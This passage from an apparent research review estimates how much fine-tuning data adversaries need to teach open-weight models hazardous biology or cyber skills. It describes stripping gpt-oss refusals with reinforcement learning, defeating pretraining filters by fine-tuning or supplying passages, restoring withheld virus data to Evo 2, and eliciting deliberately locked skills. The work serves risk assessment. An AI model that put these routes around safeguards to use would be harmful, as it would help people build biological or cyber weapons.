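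For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a long answer is more informative and harder to memorize than a multiple-choice letter. An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, which is probably less than one long worked solution.

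The quality of the demonstrations limited the result more than their number did. When the researchers used answers from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but did not recover their full skill, however many answers they were trained on. An adversary relying on a mediocre expert might face the same limit. Demonstrations on one recognizable group of problems also restored performance on others, even when the researchers had locked the skills with different passwords. This transfer may be partly an artefact of the experiment, because the same kind of training had hidden all the skills.

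A deliberately hidden skill may be easier to draw out than one the model has never used as a whole. The researchers did not compare model sizes either. But if one demonstration is often enough, a larger model could hardly need fewer. Scale would then matter mainly because it determines whether the model has the skill at all.

The same researchers define a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings out good performance, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. A model that fails this test may still need very little fine-tuning to perform well, so there is a range of cases between a hidden skill and an absent one.

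### How much has to be added

Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose a way to measure that range. They define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a set of added weights, all in compressed form. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so they searched for short programs, whose lengths give an upper bound.

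On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the three pretrained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of only 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer ones gave no substantial improvement. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the score on the same task stopped rising only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes.

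The target score therefore matters a lot. Critics of the superficial alignment hypothesis point out that a few examples rarely bring a model to its best score, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this. In their view, the hypothesis is that it takes little to reach a high score, which can be true even if the last few points take far more.

Finding a short program may still take a large dataset. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the finished program, not the data used to find it, so a small set of added weights could come from training on many thousands of examples. Their measure shows how much information the model was missing, but not how many worked answers someone would have to write to supply it.

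### Does scale help to draw out skills?

There is little direct evidence on model size, because most of these studies used a single size. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), a prompting study, examines how much explanation a model needs before it can apply a criterion for judging text. For "concise wording and clarity", a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needed only the criterion's name. The 8-billion-parameter version needed the name and a definition, and the 3-billion-parameter version needed a full explanation to do equally well. The paper uses this one criterion as an illustration, but the result fits the idea that larger models need less information to bring out what they know.

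In *LLM-as-Jev*, Li and Wagle (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among listed options. One test was sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. The smaller model improved from 22% to 64% after its best training run, while the larger one scored 69% without any fine-tuning. The larger model therefore needed no fine-tuning examples to reach 65%, a score the smaller one did not reach in any of the study's runs. The larger model also belongs to a newer generation, so the difference is not due to size alone.

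The examples may not have to be as good, either. *Input-Time Scaling* (2025) compares Ye and colleagues' dataset with a lower-quality one and reports that the advantage of the better data shrinks as models become more capable. If that holds generally, an adversary could need less expert time for the same number of examples.

### Teaching new facts

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed the open model OLMo through pretraining and found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. For this reason, *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) defines sample efficiency for facts as a curve that plots the share of facts a model recalls correctly against the number of times they appeared in the training text.

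Larger models appear to need fewer repetitions to learn new material. Tirumala and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models memorize their training text faster. *FictionalQA* (2025), which reviews later work, describes this as a consistent finding and adds that larger models can memorize text after fewer repetitions. Most of this evidence comes from testing whether models can reproduce text they saw in pretraining, which is easier than using a fact to solve a problem.

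A larger model can need fewer repetitions of each fact and still need just as many facts. Suppose a procedure depends on 200 unpublished measurements, and a small model has to see each one 50 times while a large model needs only 5. The number of training passages falls from 10,000 to 1,000, but somebody still has to know all 200 measurements. Repeating a passage takes only computing power. Unless the model can infer some measurements from others, it needs all 200, however large it is. Barnett's invented encyclopedia, on which further pretraining could save almost no data, is a similar case.

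Larger models also have no head start on facts they were not trained on. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) tested six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a set of facts before teaching them those facts. The models answered 3.8% to 6.0% of the questions correctly, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones.

### From stating a fact to using it

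Fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat a fact without enabling it to use the fact. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites the well-known example that learning "A is B" does not by itself teach a model "B is A". A model that could recite a measurement but not apply it would be of limited help in a hazardous field.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of the examples affects this. They taught Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw only the same statement of each fact, in two fixed formats. Others saw 24 varied examples for each fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, and short scenarios showing its consequences. The researchers then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine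 container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

They gave each answer a lenient grade, which credited stating the fact, and a strict grade, which required the right conclusion. After training on the repeated statement, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones, so the models could often state the fact but not use it to reach the right conclusion. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statement did not consistently help. The gaps were about the same at both sizes, so doubling the model's size did not make up for a lack of variety. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers did not look for the smallest number of varied examples that would work.

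Producing varied training examples need not take much expert time. In this experiment, Claude Sonnet 5, a model from Anthropic, wrote both the facts and the training examples. By the same method, an expert could write 200 short statements and have a model turn them into 4,800 examples, provided the model was willing to help and understood the facts well enough to draw correct consequences from them. The number of training examples would then greatly overstate the human work.

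Models can also forget old facts when they learn new ones. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues taught models 20 facts one after another, then tested them on the first 19. Models that had learned from repeated statements answered 1% of the questions correctly, while those that had learned from varied examples answered 46% correctly. An adversary with a complete dataset might avoid some of this loss by training on all the facts together.

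In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues sorted training questions by whether the model already knew the answers. The model learned unfamiliar facts more slowly than familiar ones, and learning them made it more likely to answer other questions falsely. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which reconstructs their experiment, interprets these errors as the model forgetting facts it used to know. A dataset full of new facts could therefore make a model less reliable on the background knowledge that a skill also requires.

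In Li and Wagle's experiments, factual knowledge changed little when the training examples didn't contain the relevant facts. In the three training mixtures they highlight, scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, moved by at most one percentage point at either model size. MMLU scores changed by about one point or less, apart from falls of 4.0 and 1.6 points after training only on sorting messages. Their conclusion that fine-tuning cannot add knowledge the pretrained model lacks goes too far, because nothing in the training data covered the two tests and they designed the training to keep the models close to their original behaviour. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues did add new facts, using examples written for the purpose.

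### What scale changes

What counts as new knowledge differs from one model to the next. If a fact missing from one model's pretraining text appears often enough in its successor's, an adversary can draw it out instead of teaching it. The fine-tuning data required could then drop from thousands of examples to a handful, even if the two models were the same size. Filtering the pretraining data could instead increase the number of examples needed, by removing facts that an earlier model had learned.

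| Kind of learning | What scale does to required data | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changing behaviour | Little or no fall in the number of examples, though larger models usually change more after the same training | Moderate. One study covers 24 models but measures scores instead of examples needed, and one series goes the other way. The constant number comes from simple behaviours learned during pretraining. |
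| Drawing out a skill | Probably a fall, down to zero in some cases, because larger and better-pretrained models have more of the skill already | Strong that a thousand examples or fewer can be enough. Weak on model size, because most studies used one size and better pretraining text can have the same effect. |
| Teaching new facts | Fewer repetitions of each fact, but no fall in the number of distinct facts unless pretraining comes to include them or the model can infer them | Fairly strong for memorizing text in pretraining. Weak for using new facts after fine-tuning, where the one comparison of sizes covers only a doubling. |

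## What fine-tuning experiments in hazardous fields have shown

A direct test of the second premise would fine-tune several sizes of one model series on hazardous material and record how much material each size needs to reach the same level of performance. None of the studies discussed here did exactly this. Most fine-tuned a single model. Two varied model size, one using medical text as a harmless stand-in and the other using virus proteins, but both measured how much training a model needs to match another model of its own size, a target that rises as models grow.

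### The worst case for gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They matched their resources to those of a capable attacker, who might have at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, skill in reinforcement learning and the ability to collect expert data, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

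Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. To make it better at biology, the researchers gave it access to a web browser and trained it further on a mixture of public, in-house and model-written tasks. They note that a novice probably lacks the expertise to assemble some of this data.

OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss model with o3, a closed model it had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the rest. On four tests from the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3, and 3 to 5 points more than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. In cybersecurity, it scored below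 o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that fine-tuning did not bring the model to High in either field.

The model beat human experts on one test of long written answers. It remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training tasks specifically for this weakness. More data might have closed the gap, or the model might have been unable to improve further.

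Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss-120b, and they aimed for the highest score they could reach rather than the smallest dataset that would teach the skill. Giving gpt-oss-20b the same training would have allowed at least one comparison between model sizes. They also tested the rival open-weight models without fine-tuning them for harm, so the comparison may overstate gpt-oss's lead.

### From test scores to laboratory work

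A model that answers biology questions well may still be of little use in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested this. The trial used leading models of mid-2025 with no extra fine-tuning and without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

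Four people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could have missed a substantial effect in either direction, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. From the pooled results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

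Laboratory work takes manual dexterity, familiarity with equipment and the discipline to keep samples free of contamination for days. Text may not teach these, because the person doing the work has to develop the physical skill. If the goal is for a novice to complete the whole procedure, no amount of fine-tuning data might be enough, even for a model that knows every relevant fact.

The results for individual tasks complicate this explanation. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, a largely hands-on task, at which 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). The AI group was slightly less successful at completing a DNA assembly task, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models or good fine-tuning data could reduce such errors. Manual skill is a barrier, but some of the failures came from the models'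 mistakes, so the trial is weak evidence about how much later or specially trained models could help a novice.

Manual skill matters much less in cybersecurity, where a model can carry out an attack itself. But Wallace and colleagues caution that their practice networks were simpler than real companies' networks.

### Filtering a subject out of pretraining

A developer can remove a hazardous subject from the pretraining text, so that an adversary has to supply the missing knowledge. Under the 2021 law of transfer, this should reduce the effective data transferred from pretraining and increase the fine-tuning data the adversary needs.

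In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained one 6.9-billion-parameter language model on unfiltered text and others on text without documents that contained terms linked to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge that is close to what a biological attack would require. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, compared with 25% for guessing, so the researchers made versions that are harder to answer with such shortcuts. On one version, in which the model never sees the options side by side, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance, though their general knowledge did not suffer.

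The researchers then fine-tuned the models on two passes over 24,453 scientific documents about related subjects, a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this attack more than ten times longer than models that relied on the best safeguards added after pretraining. The attack used about 600 times as many tokens as a set of a thousand long worked answers. The token comparison is loose because an expert's answers might teach more per token than research papers do.

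Filtering therefore seems to considerably increase the data needed for fine-tuning, at least for factual knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues trained models of only one size and left the effect of scale to future work.

For an adversary who already has the documents, 305 million tokens is not much. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing power for one such attack costs less than $100. The data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and suggest that collecting good data may become the main obstacle for attackers. This gives some support to one side of the open question from Casper and colleagues described in the background section. But the $200,000 also paid for the tests and for subjects other than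 biology, and nobody has measured how the effort put into a hazardous dataset affects what a model learns from it.

The obstacle is smaller where the material is already public. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that filtering biological models slows or deters adversaries but does not block them. It also warns that language models can help people remove such safeguards with less engineering skill.

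An adversary may be able to supply missing facts without fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text made this harder, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. An assessor who tests only what a filtered model has memorized could therefore overestimate how much data an adversary needs.

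Reducing the amount of pretraining text on a subject may limit a model's ability in it much less than removing that text entirely. OpenAI roughly halved several sources of biological text in the pretraining data for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found gpt-oss about as good at biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. Other differences between the models may hide an effect, but the result is what one would expect if performance changes slowly with the amount of text.

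Filtering could make a larger model need more fine-tuning data than its predecessor. If a developer drops a filter, the amount needed could fall even if the new model is no larger.

### Restoring virus data to a genome model

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next word. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants. Two teams tried to restore what the developers had left out.

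Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned the version with 7 billion parameters on the genomes of 110 human-infecting viruses. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect bacteria. They measured perplexity, which would be 4 for a model that guessed evenly among the four DNA letters. On the 110 training viruses, median perplexity fell from 3.84 to 2.16. On 12 viruses the model had not seen, it fell only from 3.83 to 3.55, which was not statistically significantly different from the control's 3.73. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the training genomes.

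The model did gain a slight ability to predict which mutations help the COVID-19 virus evade antibodies, although its training data did not include that virus. It scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A specialized tool scores 0.8, so an adversary would do better to use that tool.

In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) show that the value of virus data depends heavily on how closely related the viruses are. For each of two genera, they fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on all but one species, using about 2,600 sequences for one genus and 17,000 for the other. Within 50 training steps, which took less than an hour on one high-end processor, the model's perplexity on the missing species fell to its level on harmless DNA from the original pretraining. When the researchers left out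 a whole genus instead, 1,000 steps reduced perplexity on it by only about 20% in one virus family, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other. It is therefore hard to estimate an adversary's budget from the number of sequences without knowing how closely they are related to the target virus.

Wei and colleagues also tested how well Evo 2 ranks the effects of mutations in human viruses. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps raised the average rank correlation with laboratory measurements from 0.034 to 0.164, close to that of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out such viruses. The researchers got nearly the same correlation, 0.159, with a much simpler method, in which they left Evo 2 unchanged and fitted a linear formula to its internal activations using 5,600 measured mutations. Evo 2 evidently contained some of the relevant information despite the filter, though this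 information was missing from its ordinary output.

With the same method, 37 labelled examples were enough to predict the severity of other influenza strains in mice with a correlation of 0.46. A general language model with no training on genomes reached about 0.26, so part of that correlation may have little to do with knowledge of viruses. Wei and colleagues describe the recovered abilities as modest and not readily exploitable.

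Evo 2 comes in versions with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters, but both teams fine-tuned only the 7-billion version. Their results show that a small dataset can restore some lost ability, but not whether the largest version would need less data than the smallest.

### Experiments that varied model size

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained language models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine to stand in for a dangerous subject. They removed medical material from the pretraining text, either as whole documents or token by token. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only a thirtyfold cut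 in computation.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until each matched the unfiltered model of its own size. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. This alone does not support the second premise, because the researchers also increased the pretraining text roughly in proportion to model size. Their largest model learned from about 30 times as much text as their smallest, so it needed more medical text than the smallest unless the share fell by more than a factor of 30.

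Maiwald and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving every model the same amount of pretraining. They trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with virus proteins and with those proteins filtered out. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the 434,907 virus sequences they had withheld. Larger models needed more tokens to recover, contrary to the researchers' expectation. The table converts their compute figures into tokens. Each range runs from the last check at which a model still trailed the unfiltered model of its size to the first at which it had caught up.

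| Parameters | Tokens to catch up at predicting virus proteins | Tokens to catch up at predicting the effects of mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | at most 130 million | at most 130 million |
| 150 million | 260 to 390 million | at most 130 million |
| 650 million | 920 million to 1.05 billion | 130 to 260 million |
| 3 billion | 790 million to 1.31 billion | 260 to 390 million |

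The figures for predicting proteins come from the group of viruses that took longest to recover at 650 million parameters, mainly viruses that infect bacteria. On this measure, the ranges for the two largest models overlap, so the increase is clear only up to 650 million parameters. On the effects of mutations, the increase continues to 3 billion parameters.

Larger models took longer because each had to match an unfiltered model of the same size, and unfiltered models improve with size. Withholding virus proteins from training raised the loss on them by 0.006 at 8 million parameters and by 0.173 at 3 billion. The smallest models learned so little about viruses even without filtering that it hardly affected them. As with the effective data transferred in the 2021 study, comparing models of the same size can hide what happens at a fixed level of performance.

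The same experiments suggest the opposite trend when models are measured against a fixed level of performance. Larger filtered models generally started with better scores than smaller ones, and they also gained more from the same number of fine-tuning steps. Maiwald and colleagues observed this after 500, 2,000 and 5,000 steps, on models of up to 650 million parameters for predicting proteins and up to 3 billion for predicting the effects of mutations. A model that starts ahead and gains faster will reach a given score sooner. Testing whether a filter still protects a larger model means comparing it with its unfiltered counterpart, but judging when a model becomes dangerous requires a fixed level, and by that measure the results favour the second premise.

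This support is limited. The researchers fine-tuned models of every size on the same set of sequences, so they measured how long a model had to train, not how many distinct sequences it needed. They trained each model only once and used a single design. Their tests measure skill with virus proteins, and no benchmark yet connects that skill to the ability to cause harm.

Data that the filter had allowed could also replace some of the withheld data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model only on measured mutations in non-viral proteins. Its average correlation on virus proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, whose correlation was still 0.091 higher afterward. An adversary might therefore need fewer hazardous examples than an experiment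 with hazardous data alone would suggest, but might still need some.

There is thus almost no direct evidence that larger models need less data to learn a hazardous skill. The protein experiments suggest that larger models need less training time to reach a fixed level of performance, but not that they need a smaller dataset. None of the language-model studies discussed here measures how the data needed to reach a fixed level of a hazardous skill changes with model size, and none of the studies, including the protein experiments, yields a substitution exponent. There is no good evidence against the premise either, because none of the studies included the experiment that could refute it. Researchers could run that experiment on existing model series without producing a dangerous model by using medicine or another harmless field as a stand-in.

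## Forecasting when a hazardous skill becomes cheap to teach

Without a measured substitution exponent for any hazardous skill, a forecast has to borrow one from another task, but we can still work out what a given exponent would imply. The forecast compares the amount of data needed to teach the skill, which may fall as models improve, with the amount a particular adversary can obtain, which may rise. The adversary can teach the skill once they can obtain as much data as it requires.

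### The crossing formula

Let R be the number of examples that today's model requires, B the number that the adversary can afford, and g the substitution exponent. If the model grows by a factor of m, required data falls to R ÷ m^g. Setting this equal to B and solving for m gives

m = (R ÷ B)^(1/g)

Suppose R is 100,000 answers and B is 1,000. At the earlier rate of 20 answers a day, one expert would need about 20 years to write the larger set. The required data has to fall 100-fold, so with an exponent of 1 the model has to become 100 times larger. With the exponent of 2.1 from the 2021 law of transfer, it has to become only about 9 times larger, and with the 3.5 from English-German translation, about 4 times. The constant number of poisoned documents allowed an exponent of at most 0.3, and at 0.3 the model would have to become more than 4 million times larger.

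The growth needed depends more on g than on R or B. With g at 2.1, tripling R would raise the growth needed from 9 times to 15. With R unchanged, lowering g from 2.1 to 1 would raise it from 9 times to 100. A rough estimate of R may therefore be enough, such as the one Je and Raffel's method predicts from a few labelled examples. The method's typical error for the reading questions would change the growth needed by about a third.

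All three quantities must use the same unit. O'Neill and colleagues point out that their datasets differed 18- to 23-fold in tokens for the same number of examples, so an exponent fitted in examples may not match one fitted in tokens. A forecaster who takes g from a study that counted characters and B from an estimate of expert answers assumes that the answers stay about the same length and quality.

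The crossing point differs for each adversary. If the exponent is 2.1, a team that can write 10,000 answers reaches its crossing point after the model grows only threefold.

The curves may also never cross. If saturating gains or a transfer gap keep the requirement from falling below a floor of 2,000 examples, an adversary with 1,000 will never have enough, however large the model becomes. A floor of 500 would only delay the crossing. If the part of the requirement above that floor shrinks at the same rate, the curves would cross at about 12-fold growth instead of 9-fold.

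### From growth to a date

Forecasting a date requires an estimate of how fast models grow. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold.

Training computation is proportional to model size times the amount of training text. If developers increase both at the same rate, model size grows with the square root of computation, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the ninefold growth in the example would take 2.7 years.

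This is an illustration, and actual model sizes have not followed the square root. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o only about 200 billion. Demand had surged, and smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers trained small models on more text and trained them to imitate larger ones. Erdil did not expect sizes to keep falling, but BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* (2026) cites an estimate by market-research firm Omdia that the largest models have gained only about 5% in parameters a year since 2021.

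The table gives the time to the crossing under each assumption, with R at 100,000 and B at 1,000.

| Exponent g | Growth in size needed | Years if size follows the square root of computation | Years if size grows 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 5.7 (5.1 to 6.6) | 94 |
| 2.1 | 9 times | 2.7 (2.4 to 3.2) | 45 |
| 3.5 | 4 times | 1.6 (1.5 to 1.9) | 27 |

The ranges in brackets reflect only uncertainty about how fast computation will grow. The difference between the last two columns is much larger and comes entirely from the choice of what to measure.

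Growth in computation could slow. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year and may reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If developers did not make up for this with more chips, computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the 2.7 years in the table would become 3.4.

Affordable data can change too. If model size grows by a factor of s each year and affordable data by a factor of c, the time to the crossing is

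years = log(R ÷ B) ÷ (g · log s + log c)

*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) lists generated data among the main approaches to training with little data, and cheaper generated data would raise c. If affordable data doubled every year, the curves would cross after 1.9 years instead of 2.7. With c at its original value and g at zero, meaning that larger models saved no data, the curves would still cross after 6.6 years.

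### Why parameter count is a poor clock

Developers of closed models rarely disclose how large the models are, and outsiders can estimate their size only roughly. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure, and used 93 open-weight models of known size to relate the share of correct answers to the number of parameters. The 90% prediction interval for a new model's size runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. With an exponent of 2.1, a threefold error in size leads to a tenfold error in the estimate of required data.

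Even when a model's size is known, it doesn't reflect changes in pretraining text and methods. Ye and colleagues compared two Qwen models of equal size and found that the newer one did far better after the same fine-tuning, an improvement that a forecast based only on size would have missed.

How far off a forecast based on parameter count is may depend on the skill. Li cites an estimate that general capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. But across 100 open-weight models with known release dates, Li found no significant change over time in how many obscure facts a model of a given size could recall. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact from others, so it has to use some of its capacity to store it. Parameter count is therefore a better guide for a skill that depends on rare facts than for one that depends on reasoning. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameter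 count predicted factual recall better than the number of parameters active for each token.

Training computation has the advantage of reflecting both model size and the amount of training text. The square-root calculation leaves out the effect of the extra text, although Zhang and colleagues found that doubling the amount of text reduced the required data 2.3- to 2.6-fold. If this reduction multiplied with the reduction from model size, the estimate would fall from 2.7 years to about 1.7. For material like Barnett's invented encyclopedia, the extra text would hardly help.

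*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models with similar pretraining computation can perform very differently, because later training can greatly change performance.

General capability scores reflect all these influences. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length. Models without this training improved by 6 points a year. To use the index for forecasting, an assessor would have to fine-tune models with different scores and measure how much less data they need for each additional point.

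A general score may still predict a single skill poorly. According to the 2025 paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a 2024 study by Owen found that computation predicted models' combined performance on a large set of tasks but not their performance on individual tasks. A hazardous skill could therefore become easy to teach much earlier or later than the general trend suggests.

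### How long open-weight models lag behind

If an assessor measures the required data on a closed model, adversaries who rely on downloadable weights may have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so the estimated lag depends on the method of calculation.

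*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives separate estimates for cybersecurity as of mid-2026, based on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks. On the short tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

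Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in October 2026, using GLM-5.3 and a different measure. The two estimates are not comparable enough to show whether the gap has widened since the summer. AISI also cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

These lags are based on what models can do as released. Two models with the same score could still need different amounts of fine-tuning data, so the lag in required data may be longer or shorter. Under the square-root assumption and an exponent of 2.1, six months of growth cuts the required data by a factor of about 2.3. A six-month lag moves the crossing much less than an error in the exponent would.

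### How falling costs spread a capability

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why some actors reach a dangerous capability before others as the cost of training a model to a given level falls. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

They say such a fall has an access effect, which lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, which lets each actor reach a higher level for the same money. The largest investors therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and smaller actors reproduce them later, usually after the largest investors have moved further ahead.

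Pilz and colleagues adapted this model from a 2020 paper by Tucker and colleagues about data efficiency, so the reasoning also applies to the amount of data a skill requires. If the data needed for every skill fell tenfold, an adversary with 1,000 examples could teach a skill that used to take 10,000, and one with 10,000 examples could teach a skill that used to take 100,000. The actors with the most data would encounter each new hazardous skill first, which gives others some warning if those actors are developers who test for the skill and report what they find.

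The best-supplied actors can lose their lead if performance has a ceiling. Once a model can reliably guide someone through a procedure, further improvement adds little, and those behind catch up. Better models might help defenders stay ahead, but Pilz and colleagues warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attack may be much easier than defence.

Their basic model assumes that actors can use only the models they train themselves, an assumption they later relax. For fine-tuning, it fails as soon as a developer publishes a model's weights. Everyone then benefits from the pretraining at once, but adversaries still differ in their data, their skill and the computing power they have for fine-tuning. The spread of a capability may therefore look more like a series of steps, one at each major release, than a gradual fall in cost.

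A hazardous skill may also appear first in a smaller, specialized model. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. A forecast based on the largest language models could miss a specialized biological model.

### Fewer examples, more computation for each

The extra computation that a larger model needs for each example offsets some of the saving in data. If examples stay the same length and the number of passes over them is fixed, growth by a factor of m changes the total fine-tuning computation in proportion to

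m × m^(−g) = m^(1−g)

At an exponent of 2.1, a model 9 times larger needs a hundredth of the data and about 9% of the computation to fine-tune. At an exponent of 1, the total computation stays the same as the model grows. At 0.5, the model would have to be 10,000 times larger to need a hundredth of the data, and fine-tuning it would take 100 times as much computation. Fine-tuning a larger model therefore takes more total computation only if the exponent is below 1.

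Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, observed this in adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to fool it. They trained models to classify text, for instance as spam or ordinary email, then repeatedly attacked them and trained them on the results. Each round used 1,000 examples, a mix of attacked and ordinary text. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach the same robustness but more computation in total, so the number of rounds must have fallen by a smaller factor than model size grew.

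Here defenders benefit, because a large model needs fewer manipulated examples than a small one to become resistant. However, Howe and colleagues studied manipulated inputs, not attempts to fine-tune a model for harm.

The extra computation may matter less to an adversary than the hardware. Even when total computation falls, the hardware has to hold the larger model, and a model 9 times larger takes about 9 times the memory. An adversary with few examples and good hardware gains the most from growth in model size.

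### Predicting a skill by fine-tuning weaker models

Extrapolating from an exponent assumes that today's models already learn the skill to some measurable degree. On some tasks, models score at chance until they reach a certain size, after which scores begin to rise, a pattern researchers call emergence. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict that point using only models that had not yet reached it.

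Their method relies on the observation that fine-tuning moves the point of emergence to weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They measured how far it moved with different amounts of data, then extrapolated back to almost no data to estimate the point at which models would begin to succeed with only a few examples in the prompt.

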